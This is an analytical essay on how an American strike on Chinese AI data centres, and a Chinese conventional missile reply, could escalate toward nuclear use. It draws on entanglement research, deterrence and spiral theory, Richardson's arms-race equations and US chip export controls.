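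Like Hu, Zhu wanted to deter conventional strikes on China by threatening the American homeland, and said that he was giving his personal opinion. But unlike Hu, he was a serving military officer, and he threatened nuclear retaliation, while Hu proposes a conventional warhead. Zhu's threat contradicted China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so foreign governments could check it against an official position. They cannot do the same with Hu's threat, because the Chinese government has published no such position on data centres.

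The US State Department called Zhu's remarks highly irresponsible and hoped they did not reflect the Chinese government's views. Some members of Congress demanded his dismissal. China's Foreign Ministry described the remarks as personal, and about a week after Zhu spoke, Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing said China would not use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. Press reports later said that Zhu's university had formally reprimanded him, but he kept his career.

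Americans who distrusted China noted that Zhu, a general, had threatened hundreds of cities and received only a mild punishment, and some cited him for years as evidence that the no-first-use promise was unreliable. Others could point to the prompt reassurance from Li, the foreign minister, who ranked far above Zhu. By Godwin and Miller's method, Li's statement should count for more. But a reassurance attracts less attention than a threat, and an analyst who fears failing to foresee a real attack has an incentive to remember the threat.

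Dmitry Medvedev's position in the summer of 2025 was different because he was a former Russian president who still held a senior post, though Putin controlled Russia's weapons. On 28 July President Trump shortened the deadline he had given Russia for ending the war in Ukraine. Medvedev replied on social media that every new ultimatum was a step towards war between Russia and the United States. Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev reminded Trump of Dead Hand, the Soviet retaliation system.

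The next day, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power, and outsiders could not check whether they had moved. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, did not respond until 4 August, when he said that American submarines were always on duty, that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric, and that Putin set Russia's foreign policy. Trump and Putin met in Alaska on 15 August.

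Peskov's calm reply helped the quarrel pass without a military crisis, but the episode still shows the risk of statements like Hu's. Trump, who had access to all of America's intelligence on Russia, responded to a social media post by Medvedev by announcing a movement of forces. If Moscow had actually detected submarines approaching at a tense moment, its commanders would have had to interpret the movement without knowing how seriously Trump had taken Medvedev.

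### How Hu reads Stokes, and how Americans read Hu

Hu treats Stokes's report much as Americans treat Chinese commentary. In his post, he says that CNAS has long advised the American government on China, and that one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. He treats the report as more than one man's opinion because its author could return to office. Peng Jiahao, the Shanghai researcher whose comments 看看新闻全球眼 reported, saw the proposal as part of an American current of thought that treats AGI as a weapon to contain, like the nuclear bomb, whereas he considers it a foundation for other technologies, like the internet.

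Recent history gives Hu some support. In January 1998 a group of former officials and foreign policy writers published a letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power. Two of the signatories, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, were running the Defense Department when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. A foreign government that had dismissed the letter as private opinion would have missed an early sign of what those men wanted.

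However, people who propose a strike may not carry one out when they later hold office. In June 2006 two former Pentagon officials, Ashton Carter and William Perry, proposed in the *Washington Post* that the United States destroy a North Korean missile on its launch pad. The Bush administration declined, and North Korea launched the missile, which failed. Carter returned to government and became defence secretary in 2015, but never carried out such a strike. By then North Korea had tested nuclear weapons, and Carter would have had to answer for the consequences of a strike, which he did not have to do when he wrote the article.

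Stokes's future is harder to predict than Hu implies. He served under Obama, so his return to a senior post probably depends on an election, and he would then be one of many people advising on policy. His report suggests that respectable Washington analysts will now discuss such strikes, but it is weaker evidence that the government intends one. The discussion still matters to Chinese planners, because officials often choose from options that outside analysts have already worked out.

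American readers make a similar inference about Hu. During the trade war of 2019, when he still edited *Global Times*, reporters and traders followed his tweets for hints of Beijing's next move, and markets sometimes moved with them. This was sensible as long as readers treated his hints as uncertain, because the party owned the paper and Hu talked to officials. He is no longer the editor, so there is less reason to think he knows what the leadership is planning.

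The two inferences rest on different evidence. Chinese censors could have removed Hu's post, so its survival is some evidence of what Beijing will tolerate today. Washington does not approve think-tank reports before publication, so the publication of Stokes's report is not comparable evidence about the Trump administration. On the other hand, American analysts regularly join the government, whereas a retired Chinese editor has almost no chance of doing so. Readers who apply their own country's rules to a foreign text are therefore likely to misread it. A Chinese reader may assume that CNAS needed permission to publish, and an American may assume that Hu is an independent pundit.

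Press coverage can add to the misunderstanding by making both men seem to speak for their governments. 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*, published in Taiwan on 7 September, called Hu a Chinese Communist "wolf warrior", a common term for aggressive Chinese diplomats and commentators. The headline placed his missile threat after a Washington think tank's appeal to the White House. The article's summary described growing US-China competition over the military use of AI, but did not mention that Hu's missile would carry a conventional warhead. A hurried reader could conclude that the US government had proposed a strike and the Chinese government had threatened to retaliate, possibly with a nuclear missile, although neither government had spoken.

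An official Chinese response to a related American plan had sounded quite different six months earlier. Press reports said that the Pentagon was discussing with AI companies how to search Chinese power grids and other networks automatically for weaknesses to exploit in a conflict. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokesperson Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace and said that China would protect its cyber security "with all measures necessary".

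Mao named no weapon or target and did not say what would trigger a response. Her statement ranks near the bottom of the official scale, but it has more authority than anything Hu writes. It leaves Beijing free to respond with a protest, a cyberattack or nothing. She also said China had conveyed its deep concern to the United States through several channels. If Beijing has a policy on attacks against its data centres, American officials may first hear of it in private, while public debate in both countries is still about Hu.

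## How a strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear use

Stokes and Hu were both writing as private citizens, and Hu wants a conventional warhead on the missile fired at the American homeland. Washington and Beijing would each have to make several more decisions before an air raid on a data centre led to a nuclear explosion, and either could stop at almost any of them. But they would be deciding quickly, with poor information, while using conventional forces that overlap with nuclear ones.

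### The American strike

China has built many of its large data centres far inland. One site, Horinger in Inner Mongolia, is about 400 kilometres west of Beijing. One of the three large missile silo fields that China began building around 2020 is roughly 300 kilometres further west. If American bombers flew towards Horinger, Chinese officers tracking them would be unable to tell from their course alone whether the target was the data centre or the silos. Robert Johnson warned in 1964, before China had any nuclear missiles that an attack could destroy, that China might mistake bombers heading deep inland for the start of a major attack.

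China could not tell from the type of aircraft whether an American strike was nuclear. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out in *Is It a Nuke?* (2020) that every American aircraft with a nuclear mission also has a conventional one. The United States does not separate the two roles by base or by unit, so a bomber sent to attack a data centre with conventional bombs would look the same as one carrying nuclear weapons.

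The United States might also have to attack China's air defences first. In June 2025 it needed only seven stealth bombers and some cruise missiles to hit Iran's main nuclear sites, but Israel had already spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences. China's defences are much stronger. To reach several sites and get the crews home, American planners would want to destroy or jam radars, anti-aircraft batteries and the communications between them. Some of that equipment probably also protects China's nuclear forces.

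Specialists call this overlap entanglement. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several forms of it. Conventional weapons may be able to destroy nuclear forces or their command links. A missile may come in nuclear and conventional versions that look alike. The same radar or satellite may serve both nuclear and conventional operations, and units of both kinds may share a base.

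In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike that hits equipment shared by nuclear and conventional forces but is meant only to help win the conventional fight. An American commander might destroy a Chinese radar to protect bombers. Chinese leaders would know only that they had lost part of the system they rely on to detect a nuclear attack or respond to one.

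The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has worked out how a series of such attacks might look to Beijing. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) and *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021), her testimony to a congressional commission, she considers a conventional war over Taiwan. In her scenario, American forces destroy Chinese radars and air defences, which opens corridors through which they could later attack China's nuclear missiles. They also sink the submarines that protect China's missile-carrying submarines, and knock out the coastal transmitters that send orders to both.

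Each of these attacks has a conventional purpose and need not alarm Chinese leaders by itself. But together the attacks might convince them that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear force, perhaps before overthrowing them. They would find this hard to check, because American forces try to blind an opponent early in a war. Talmadge thinks they might then use a few nuclear weapons while they still could. They might destroy the air bases that most threatened their missiles, or set off a warhead at sea as a warning.

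Talmadge considers the absolute risk very low and says that this last step is her own deduction. She also notes that a war over Taiwan would leave several brigades of intercontinental missiles in the far west untouched. That is less reassuring for strikes on data centres, because bombers heading for Inner Mongolia would be flying towards some of China's silos. But a one-night raid would do far less damage than the campaign she describes, and would probably not hit the submarines or their transmitters.

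Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, thinks the danger of nuclear use is very small. In his reply to Talmadge, Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he says that she does not discuss how high the nuclear threshold would be in a conflict between the two countries, and that her argument depends on the United States immediately launching a full-scale air and missile assault. A raid on a few data centres would start smaller than that, but it could escalate.

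Chinese specialists are also calm about the risk of nuclear use. *Dangerous Confidence?* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2019) draws on Chinese writings on nuclear strategy and interviews with members of China's strategic community, 24 of them according to The World (2019). These experts doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started, which implies that Chinese leaders would avoid even limited use. This view was supported by China's doctrine, which planned only for retaliation, and by its lack of tactical nuclear weapons at the time. China could also pressure an enemy with cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles.

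Given these findings, China is very unlikely to answer a raid on data centres with a deliberate nuclear strike. There is less reason for confidence if Chinese leaders misunderstand what is happening in a crisis. In 1969 Lin Biao put China's missiles on alert because he expected an attack that never came. Cunningham and Fravel worry that confident Chinese officials may fail to notice a growing nuclear risk. They find that Americans worry more than the Chinese about accidental escalation, but are also more confident that a nuclear war could stay limited. An American president might therefore use one or two nuclear weapons as a warning, and Chinese leaders might take this as the start of an unlimited war.

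The conflict would be easiest to stop right after the raid. Washington could tell Beijing that the operation was over and show it by sending no more aircraft. But the assurance would come from a government that had just attacked China without warning. American commanders would also be studying satellite pictures of the damage, and might want to strike again at whatever they had missed.

### China's reply in the region

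Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, recalls people repeatedly asking, at a conference and in wargames, how China would respond to American strikes in particular places. Evidence is scarce because the United States has never deliberately bombed the mainland of a nuclear-armed China.

Beijing could respond with a cyberattack instead of missiles. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress, says China can disrupt critical infrastructure, such as an American gas pipeline, for days or weeks. A cyberattack that cut the power to American data centres would be close to a reply in kind and would avoid attacking a third country. The fighting might end there, especially if the American raid had killed few people.

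Hu instead wants China to fire on American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific. The Department of Defense estimates that Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometres) from the mainland. American bases in Japan, the Philippines and Guam are within that range. The US-Japan security treaty would apply to an attack on Japanese territory, even if Japan had opposed the American raid and the bombers had flown from Missouri, as they did to strike Iran in 2025.

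Data centres would draw other countries into a conflict between the United States and China. After damaging Amazon's sites in the Gulf, Iran declared 18 large technology companies military targets, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars note in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They see the new cluster of data centres in Johor, Malaysia, as a possible flashpoint in a war with China. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, and think China would more likely press the Malaysian government to cut off American companies. China could also try to restrict the flow of data from Johor to Singapore, which gives the US military logistical support.

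Guam blurs Hu's distinction between regional and homeland targets, because it is American territory and its people are American citizens. The DF-26, the missile best suited to hitting Guam, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and crews can reportedly switch between the two quickly. American officers on Guam would therefore have to guess whether an incoming warhead was nuclear, even if China never fired an intercontinental missile.

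The United States would then want to destroy the launchers before they fired again. Talmadge points out that any attack on the DF-26 force also weakens China's nuclear force, even if every missile is carrying a conventional warhead. China may have wanted this overlap so that the United States would hesitate to attack the missiles. An American president could stop the escalation here by leaving the launchers alone. But American forces would then have to endure further attacks from missiles they might be able to destroy, and few commanders would recommend that for long.

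China could also unintentionally make American officials fear a nuclear strike. To get its conventional missiles past American defences, it might attack the satellites that detect launches. Those satellites also warn of a nuclear attack, so American officials could mistake an attack on them for preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this error "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018).

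Even officials who did not expect a nuclear strike might feel pressed for time. American strategy includes plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others in flight. Both tasks require satellites and communications. If China was steadily destroying these systems, officials might believe they had to act before they lost the ability to limit the damage. Acton calls this problem the "damage-limitation window". Acton and colleagues expect Washington to begin by protecting its remaining systems, perhaps by attacking anti-satellite weapons deep inside China. Chinese leaders might see those strikes as more evidence that the United States was targeting their nuclear forces.

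### A conventional missile fired at the United States

Until recently it was unclear whether China had a suitable weapon for Hu's proposed attack on the American homeland. TWZ's *China May Acquire Conventionally Armed ICBMs*, which covered an earlier Pentagon report, described American concern that China might be looking to develop a conventionally armed ICBM. In December 2024 the Pentagon still wrote only that Beijing "may also be exploring" such missiles. Global Times (2024) quoted that passage in an article on the Chinese defence ministry's response. A ministry spokesman told the United States to stop fabricating false narratives.

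A year later, the Department of Defense included the DF-27 in a table of conventional weapons that China had fielded, classing it as an ICBM with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. According to *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025), this makes China the first country publicly assessed to have an operational conventional ICBM. The table does not give the number of DF-27s China has.

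The DF-27 could reach only Alaska, Hawaii and the north-western corner of the mainland United States. Seattle is about 7,400 kilometres from north-eastern China, but San Francisco is about 8,200 and the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee about 10,000. To hit anything further away with a conventional warhead, China would have to use a longer-range missile that Americans know as a nuclear weapon.

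The places within range are also close to parts of the American nuclear system. The Navy bases its Pacific missile submarines across Puget Sound from Seattle, and Alaska has an early-warning radar and most of the interceptors that defend the country. Even if China aimed at an ordinary airfield or data centre, for much of the flight American officers could not rule out an attack on the submarine base, the radar or the interceptors.

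American satellites would detect the launch first, from the heat of the rocket engines, which burn for only a few minutes. Radars would then track the missile and estimate where it would land. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the United States and Russia use two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before authorising retaliation. This guards against a faulty sensor, but neither kind can show whether a warhead is nuclear. The Washington Times (2024) reported the Pentagon's assessment that the DF-27 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. It can also carry a hypersonic glider, which flies lower than an ordinary warhead and can change course. Acton notes that missile-warning radars would barely detect a glider, so officers might lose track of where it was and where it was heading.

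An ICBM takes about half an hour to reach the United States from China, and a DF-27 aimed at Seattle would take slightly less. Once sensors had confirmed the launch and officers had reached the president, perhaps 15 minutes would remain. Apart from trying to shoot the missile down, the president could either wait or order a nuclear launch. Acton describes a long and bitter argument about what a government would do in this position. Optimists argue that a few incoming missiles would not endanger the government's nuclear forces, so it would have no reason to hurry. Pessimists fear that the government would see the missiles as the start of a much larger attack, and they consider even a small chance of that unacceptable.

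The optimists have the better case if China fires only one missile. The United States has nuclear-armed submarines at sea that would survive it, so a president would lose very little by waiting to see whether the explosion was nuclear, which would be obvious within half an hour. The closest precedent is also mildly encouraging. In 1995 Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American nuclear missile and did not retaliate. But that happened in peacetime, and specialists still disagree about how close Russia came to reacting.

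American officials would learn more about whether an attack was nuclear from the number of missiles and any advance notice than from their sensors. Suppose, with invented figures, that before the launch they see a 5 per cent chance that any Chinese missile attack on the homeland would be nuclear. If China then announces a conventional strike and fires one missile, as it would in 2 per cent of nuclear attacks and 50 per cent of conventional ones, the chance that the warhead is nuclear falls to about 0.2 per cent (0.05 × 0.02 ÷ (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.5)). If China instead fires 20 missiles without notice, as it would in 60 per cent of nuclear attacks and 5 per cent of conventional ones, the chance that the attack is nuclear rises to about 39 per cent.

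Hu's plan is therefore least dangerous if China fires only one missile, though that is also the easiest attack to intercept. China would lose little by notifying the United States before the launch, since Hu cares more about hitting American soil than about the damage. China did so before it fired an unarmed ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, but the two countries have no regular arrangement for such notices, and Americans would have less reason to trust one during a war.

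The launch site might also help American officials judge whether a missile is nuclear. Acton finds that China appears to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, so a launch from a known conventional base would be somewhat reassuring. But once mobile launchers leave their bases, the two kinds may operate in the same areas, and China tries to hide their movements. The Department of Defense reports that China's military sees firing an ICBM, even into the open ocean, as a way to send a nuclear warning during a crisis. American officials who knew this might take a conventional launch as a nuclear signal.

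The United States considered a similar weapon in 2006, when the Bush administration asked Congress for money to put conventional warheads on about two dozen submarine-launched Trident missiles. It wanted to be able to hit a terrorist camp or a missile site anywhere in the world within an hour. The same submarines would also have carried nuclear Tridents. Vladimir Putin warned that another nuclear power might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack and respond with its full nuclear force. Supporters thought advance notice and inspections would prevent such a mistake, but Congress refused to fund the deployment, largely because of this risk.

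Hu's missile would be harder to explain than a conventional Trident. The Bush administration wanted the conventional version for attacks on terrorists or small states, and Russia would mainly have worried about a missile passing nearby. Hu's missile would be heading for the country that detected it, and the two countries would already be fighting. But American warning sensors are better than Russia's were in 2006, so the United States would be less likely to mistake one missile for many.

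Acton thinks that confusion before a launch is more dangerous than confusion during the flight, because it can last for weeks and gives a government time to do something rash. China would probably move its DF-27 launchers out of their bases early in the crisis to protect them. A government may disperse missiles to prepare for a launch, to send a warning or to keep them safe, and an outsider may be unable to tell which (Perkovich 2026). If American officials thought the launchers were nuclear, they might put their own forces on alert. The mistaken belief that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt helped cause an American nuclear alert during the 1973 Middle East war. If American officials thought the launchers were conventional, they might attack them and destroy nuclear missiles by mistake.

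The impact would end the uncertainty about the warhead, but the president would have to respond to an attack that might have killed Americans at home. The president could hit a comparable target in China and offer to stop there. Many advisers would instead want to destroy the remaining DF-27s, along with the radars and command posts that support them. That would be the kind of attack on China's nuclear forces that Talmadge fears, except that it would be deliberate.

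### The nuclear decision

The Department of Defense put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600, with more in production. The Federation of American Scientists, where Kristensen and Korda work, estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads, around 1,800 of them deployed. Neither country could expect to escape terrible damage by striking first, but Chinese leaders have more reason to worry about losing their weapons, because an attack that destroyed 300 warheads would take about half of China's stockpile but less than a tenth of the American one.

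China promises not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. If it keeps that promise, it will not respond to a conventional attack on its data centres, bases or cities with a nuclear strike. Acton and colleagues found that nearly all Chinese analysts strongly trusted the promise, while foreign officials and experts were more sceptical. The main doubt is whether China would keep it if conventional attacks hit its nuclear forces. According to Talmadge, some Chinese officers have publicly argued that China should signal that it might use nuclear weapons if a conventional war threatened those forces or the regime's survival. The Chinese government has not adopted that view.

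More recent developments make the promise harder to interpret. The Department of Defense believes that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to deter other countries from joining a conventional war, which is hard to reconcile with never using them first. It also thinks China is probably developing warheads with a yield below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and that the DF-26 would be well suited to carrying them. Cunningham and Fravel's earlier study cited China's lack of such weapons as part of the evidence that it had no plans for limited nuclear war. Small warheads would give China's leaders a new option, but they do not show that China would strike first, since it could also use them to retaliate.

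China also appears to be moving towards launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. In December 2024 China fired several ICBMs in quick succession, as it would need to do in a launch on warning. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, although Korda and his colleagues could not confirm this from commercial satellite images.

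Launch on warning would protect China's silo-based missiles from a surprise attack, but would leave little time to correct a mistake. If an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the alert takes four and the silo crews need five to launch, Chinese leaders have 21 minutes to decide. If a submarine fires the missile from much closer and it arrives in 15 minutes, they have six. A false alarm could also lead China to break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first without meaning to, because its leaders would believe they were retaliating.

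The early stages of the conflict would make such a mistake more likely. China probably relies on ground-based radars to confirm satellite alerts. An American raid might destroy the same radars to protect bombers, which would remove that check against false warnings. Acton expects that China might adopt launch on warning only during a crisis, and warns that attacks on its warning system could then make leaders fear they had to use their missiles or lose them.

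The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that a president might consider using them after a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack", such as an attack on civilian populations or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. A conventional missile strike on a large American data centre could count as an attack on infrastructure, and one on the early-warning radar in Alaska would clearly count as an attack on warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review used a narrower phrase, "high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Both phrases are vague, and neither obliges a president to act.

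Acton considers the 2018 threat disproportionate and likely to sound like bluster. It is hard to believe that a president would start a nuclear war over one conventional warhead, especially against a country that could destroy American cities in return. But Chinese leaders could not be certain the threat was empty. They would be watching for signs of an American nuclear strike just when the United States had the strongest reasons to put its forces on alert.

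The missile aimed at the homeland is the most dramatic part of Hu's plan, but it may not account for most of the nuclear risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after an American raid there is a 50 per cent chance of Chinese attacks on regional bases. In three out of ten such cases China also fires at the American homeland, and one in ten of those conflicts becomes nuclear. If China leaves the homeland alone, one in 25 does:

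With a homeland strike: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5 per cent

Without one: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.04 = 1.4 per cent

The total risk is 2.9 per cent. If China gave up the idea of hitting the US homeland and nothing else changed, the risk would fall by only about a third, to 2 per cent (0.5 × 0.04), because fighting over the regional bases already involves the DF-26, the radars and the warning satellites.

### Chinese fears of American AI

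*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* review, published in November 2026, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to the review, Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help the United States detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. China's deterrent depends on enough of those missiles surviving a first strike.

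Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their prediction is not evidence that the United States has such a system or would let a president rely on it. But if the Chinese government believed the prediction, it would have another reason to keep its missiles ready to launch.

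Stokes told the newspaper that the American lead in advanced chips adds to China's worry. His report treats Chinese data centres as places where China might develop a decisive technology. A Chinese officer who accepts the studies may see the same data centres as part of the answer to American AI, because China would need computing power to improve its warning systems, hide its missiles or help them get past American defences. China is already testing AI for the last of these purposes, according to Stanciuc.

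An American raid on Chinese data centres might alarm Beijing even if the bombers avoided every radar and silo. It would weaken China's AI but leave intact the American AI that Chinese researchers expect to be used to find China's missiles. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike still apply, and China can also put missiles on submarines. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine test-fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, as Kristensen and colleagues report. But American analysts cannot reassure Chinese leaders by explaining how difficult a disarming strike would be, because a government planning one would say the same.

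## How threats and precautions feed each other, and what could slow them

American officials who prepare for a surprise Chinese breakthrough and Chinese officials who prepare for an American raid can both say they are taking precautions. Those precautions can prevent a war or help to start one, depending largely on why the other side is hostile. Firmness is usually the right response to an opponent driven by ambition, but it can be the worst response if the opponent is acting out of fear.

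### Ambition or fear

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out this problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his deterrence model, war starts when an aggressive state doubts its opponent's strength or nerve. Concessions encourage it to demand more, as Hitler did after the Munich agreement of 1938, and firmness stops it. In his spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each arms to protect itself, but the other mistakes this for preparation to attack, so firmness provokes the hostility it was meant to prevent. The usual example is Europe before 1914.

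Jervis thought spirals are hard to escape because leaders who mean no harm often assume that their opponent knows this. When the opponent arms, they conclude that it must be planning an attack, because they believe it has nothing to fear from them. Hu makes this assumption about China. He expects American hardliners to strike unless they fear missiles, but doesn't consider that a Chinese force of 1,000 warheads might frighten other Americans into supporting the hardliners. An American who regards a list of Chinese data centres to bomb as ordinary contingency planning makes the same mistake about the United States.

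The two models imply opposite policies, so a government needs a way to tell which one applies. The table shows what Washington could look for in China's behaviour, and Beijing could look for the same things in American behaviour.

| Evidence | An ambitious China | A frightened China |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an American threat | Backs off, or waits for a better moment | Arms faster and hides more |
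| Response to an American concession | Demands more | Relaxes or makes a concession of its own |
| Military spending | Favours forces that can seize territory | Favours forces that can survive an attack |
| Timing of tough behaviour | When rivals look weak | When rivals look dangerous |

Real cases are seldom this clear. China's new missile silos could protect its nuclear force from a first strike, but a safer nuclear force could also make Beijing bolder over Taiwan. A frightened state may also back down. In 1969 Soviet threats brought China to the negotiating table, as the deterrence model predicts, but they also led Lin Biao to put the country's missiles on alert, as the spiral model predicts.

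A state can probably learn most about a rival's intentions by making an unrequested concession that would do the state little harm if the rival gave nothing in return. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Khrushchev may have wanted a treaty anyway after the Cuban missile crisis, but the kind of aggressor described in Jervis's deterrence model would have treated the offer as weakness.

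In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that spirals are worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Both conditions apply to AI data centres, because they are hard to protect and the same chips can be used to design a weapon or run an online shop. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a related problem in which two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI carefully or to go faster and neglect the risks. If they think the advantage of being first outweighs the dangers of haste, both are likely to rush, even if each would prefer that neither did. Cooperation becomes more stable when they fear the dangers more than they value the lead.

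Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, doubts that fear alone explains the military AI race. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection on American and Chinese AI from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), he warns that the two countries could win the race and still lose their security. But he denies that the race is a pure security dilemma, because neither side is satisfied with the status quo and both hope new technology will change it in their favour. If he is right, reassurance can remove only part of the motive for racing.

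### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. If x and y are the arms of two states:

Rate of change of x = k·y − a·x + g

Rate of change of y = l·x − b·y + h

In Richardson's model, a state adds arms faster when its rival has more of them. Reactivity (k and l for the two states) is the strength of this reaction. Fatigue (a and b) is how much the cost of the arms a state already has slows its build-up. Grievance (g and h) covers the ambitions and resentments that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

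Suppose that the two states are equal, with fatigue of 1, grievance of 1 and reactivity of k. They stop adding arms when k·x − x + 1 = 0, so the level settles at:

x = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

| Reactivity (k) | Final level of arms | Years to get halfway there from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1 or more | No limit | Never settles |

The last column assumes that the equations measure change per year. With k at 0.9, arms are only halfway to their limit after seven years, so an observer might struggle to tell a race that will level off from one that will not.

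When reactivity is high, an increase in one state's grievance also raises both states' levels by nearly the same amount. If k is 0.9 and the American grievance doubles to 2, the final American level rises from 10 to about 15.3, and China's rises from 10 to about 14.7 even though its own grievance has not changed. With k at 0.5, the same change raises the American level from 2 to about 3.3 and the Chinese level from 2 to only about 2.7.

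Jervis's disagreement is partly about the sign of k. In a spiral, k is positive because each state responds to the other's arms with more of its own. If American strength persuaded China that competing was hopeless, China's k would be negative. But deterrence means more than this, since a state may keep arming and still be too cautious to attack.

Richardson tested his equations on the arms race between France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other before 1914. Their combined military spending rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases fitted his prediction closely. But there were only four increases, and many other formulas would also have fitted them.

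Lewis Fry Richardson admitted that his arms-race equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They leave out leaders who bargain, plan ahead or decide that they have enough weapons. They treat arms as a single quantity, although an air-defence battery and a bomber have very different effects on a rival. They also ignore secrecy by assuming that each side knows what the other has.

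The equations also do not predict war. Michael Wallace, a political scientist, reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 disputes between great powers in an arms race had ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. Critics pointed out that he had split the world wars into many pairs of enemies, which inflated the first figure. When Paul Diehl counted the cases again in 1983 using different rules, most of the difference disappeared.

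### From chip controls to warheads

A compute war is a cycle in which two states attack, or prepare to attack, each other's AI computing infrastructure. The United States and China have already taken several steps that might lead to one, though often for other reasons.

The best-documented step is the American restriction on chip sales. China has responded by developing its own chips, smuggling in foreign ones and renting computing power abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again and applied them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, because it was trying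 to build its own supply chain.

The claim that these controls make a strike more likely is conjecture, and they could instead make one less likely. They make a surprise Chinese breakthrough less likely, which weakens the American motive for bombing. But they also make destroyed chips harder to replace. And if Chinese companies can no longer rent machines in Malaysia or the Gulf, they will rely more on data centres in mainland China, which American bombers could attack without hitting a third country.

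Both countries also have reason to worry about hackers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by Beijing, obtained lasting access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. American agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis. *Red Kraken*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites this assessment in its account of the center's cyber exercise. Press reports of a Pentagon plan to search Chinese power grids for weaknesses prompted Mao Ning's protest in March.

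Either side's hackers could also use access to a power grid to attack data centres. Nobody has shown publicly that either government has prepared such an attack on a particular AI site. A defender who finds an intruder in the grid would still have to consider the possibility, because access used for spying can often be used later for sabotage. The security scholar Ben Buchanan calls this the "cybersecurity dilemma".

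There is much less evidence that fear of bombing has led China to bury or hide its AI data centres. The internet company Tencent built a data centre in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province years before Stokes wrote his report, and the tunnels help keep the machines cool. An American analyst who saw a similar project today might interpret it as preparation for war.

Missile defence connects data centres with nuclear weapons. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on the shield later named Golden Dome, which is meant to stop missiles from major powers as well as from states such as North Korea. Chinese officials have complained for decades that American missile defences threaten their deterrent, although it is unclear how much of China's build-up this explains. Hu's proposal would probably strengthen the American case for the shield, because the shield would have its best chance against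 a single conventional missile. China could then justify building more missiles to get through it. That last step is conjecture, but it follows a Cold War pattern.

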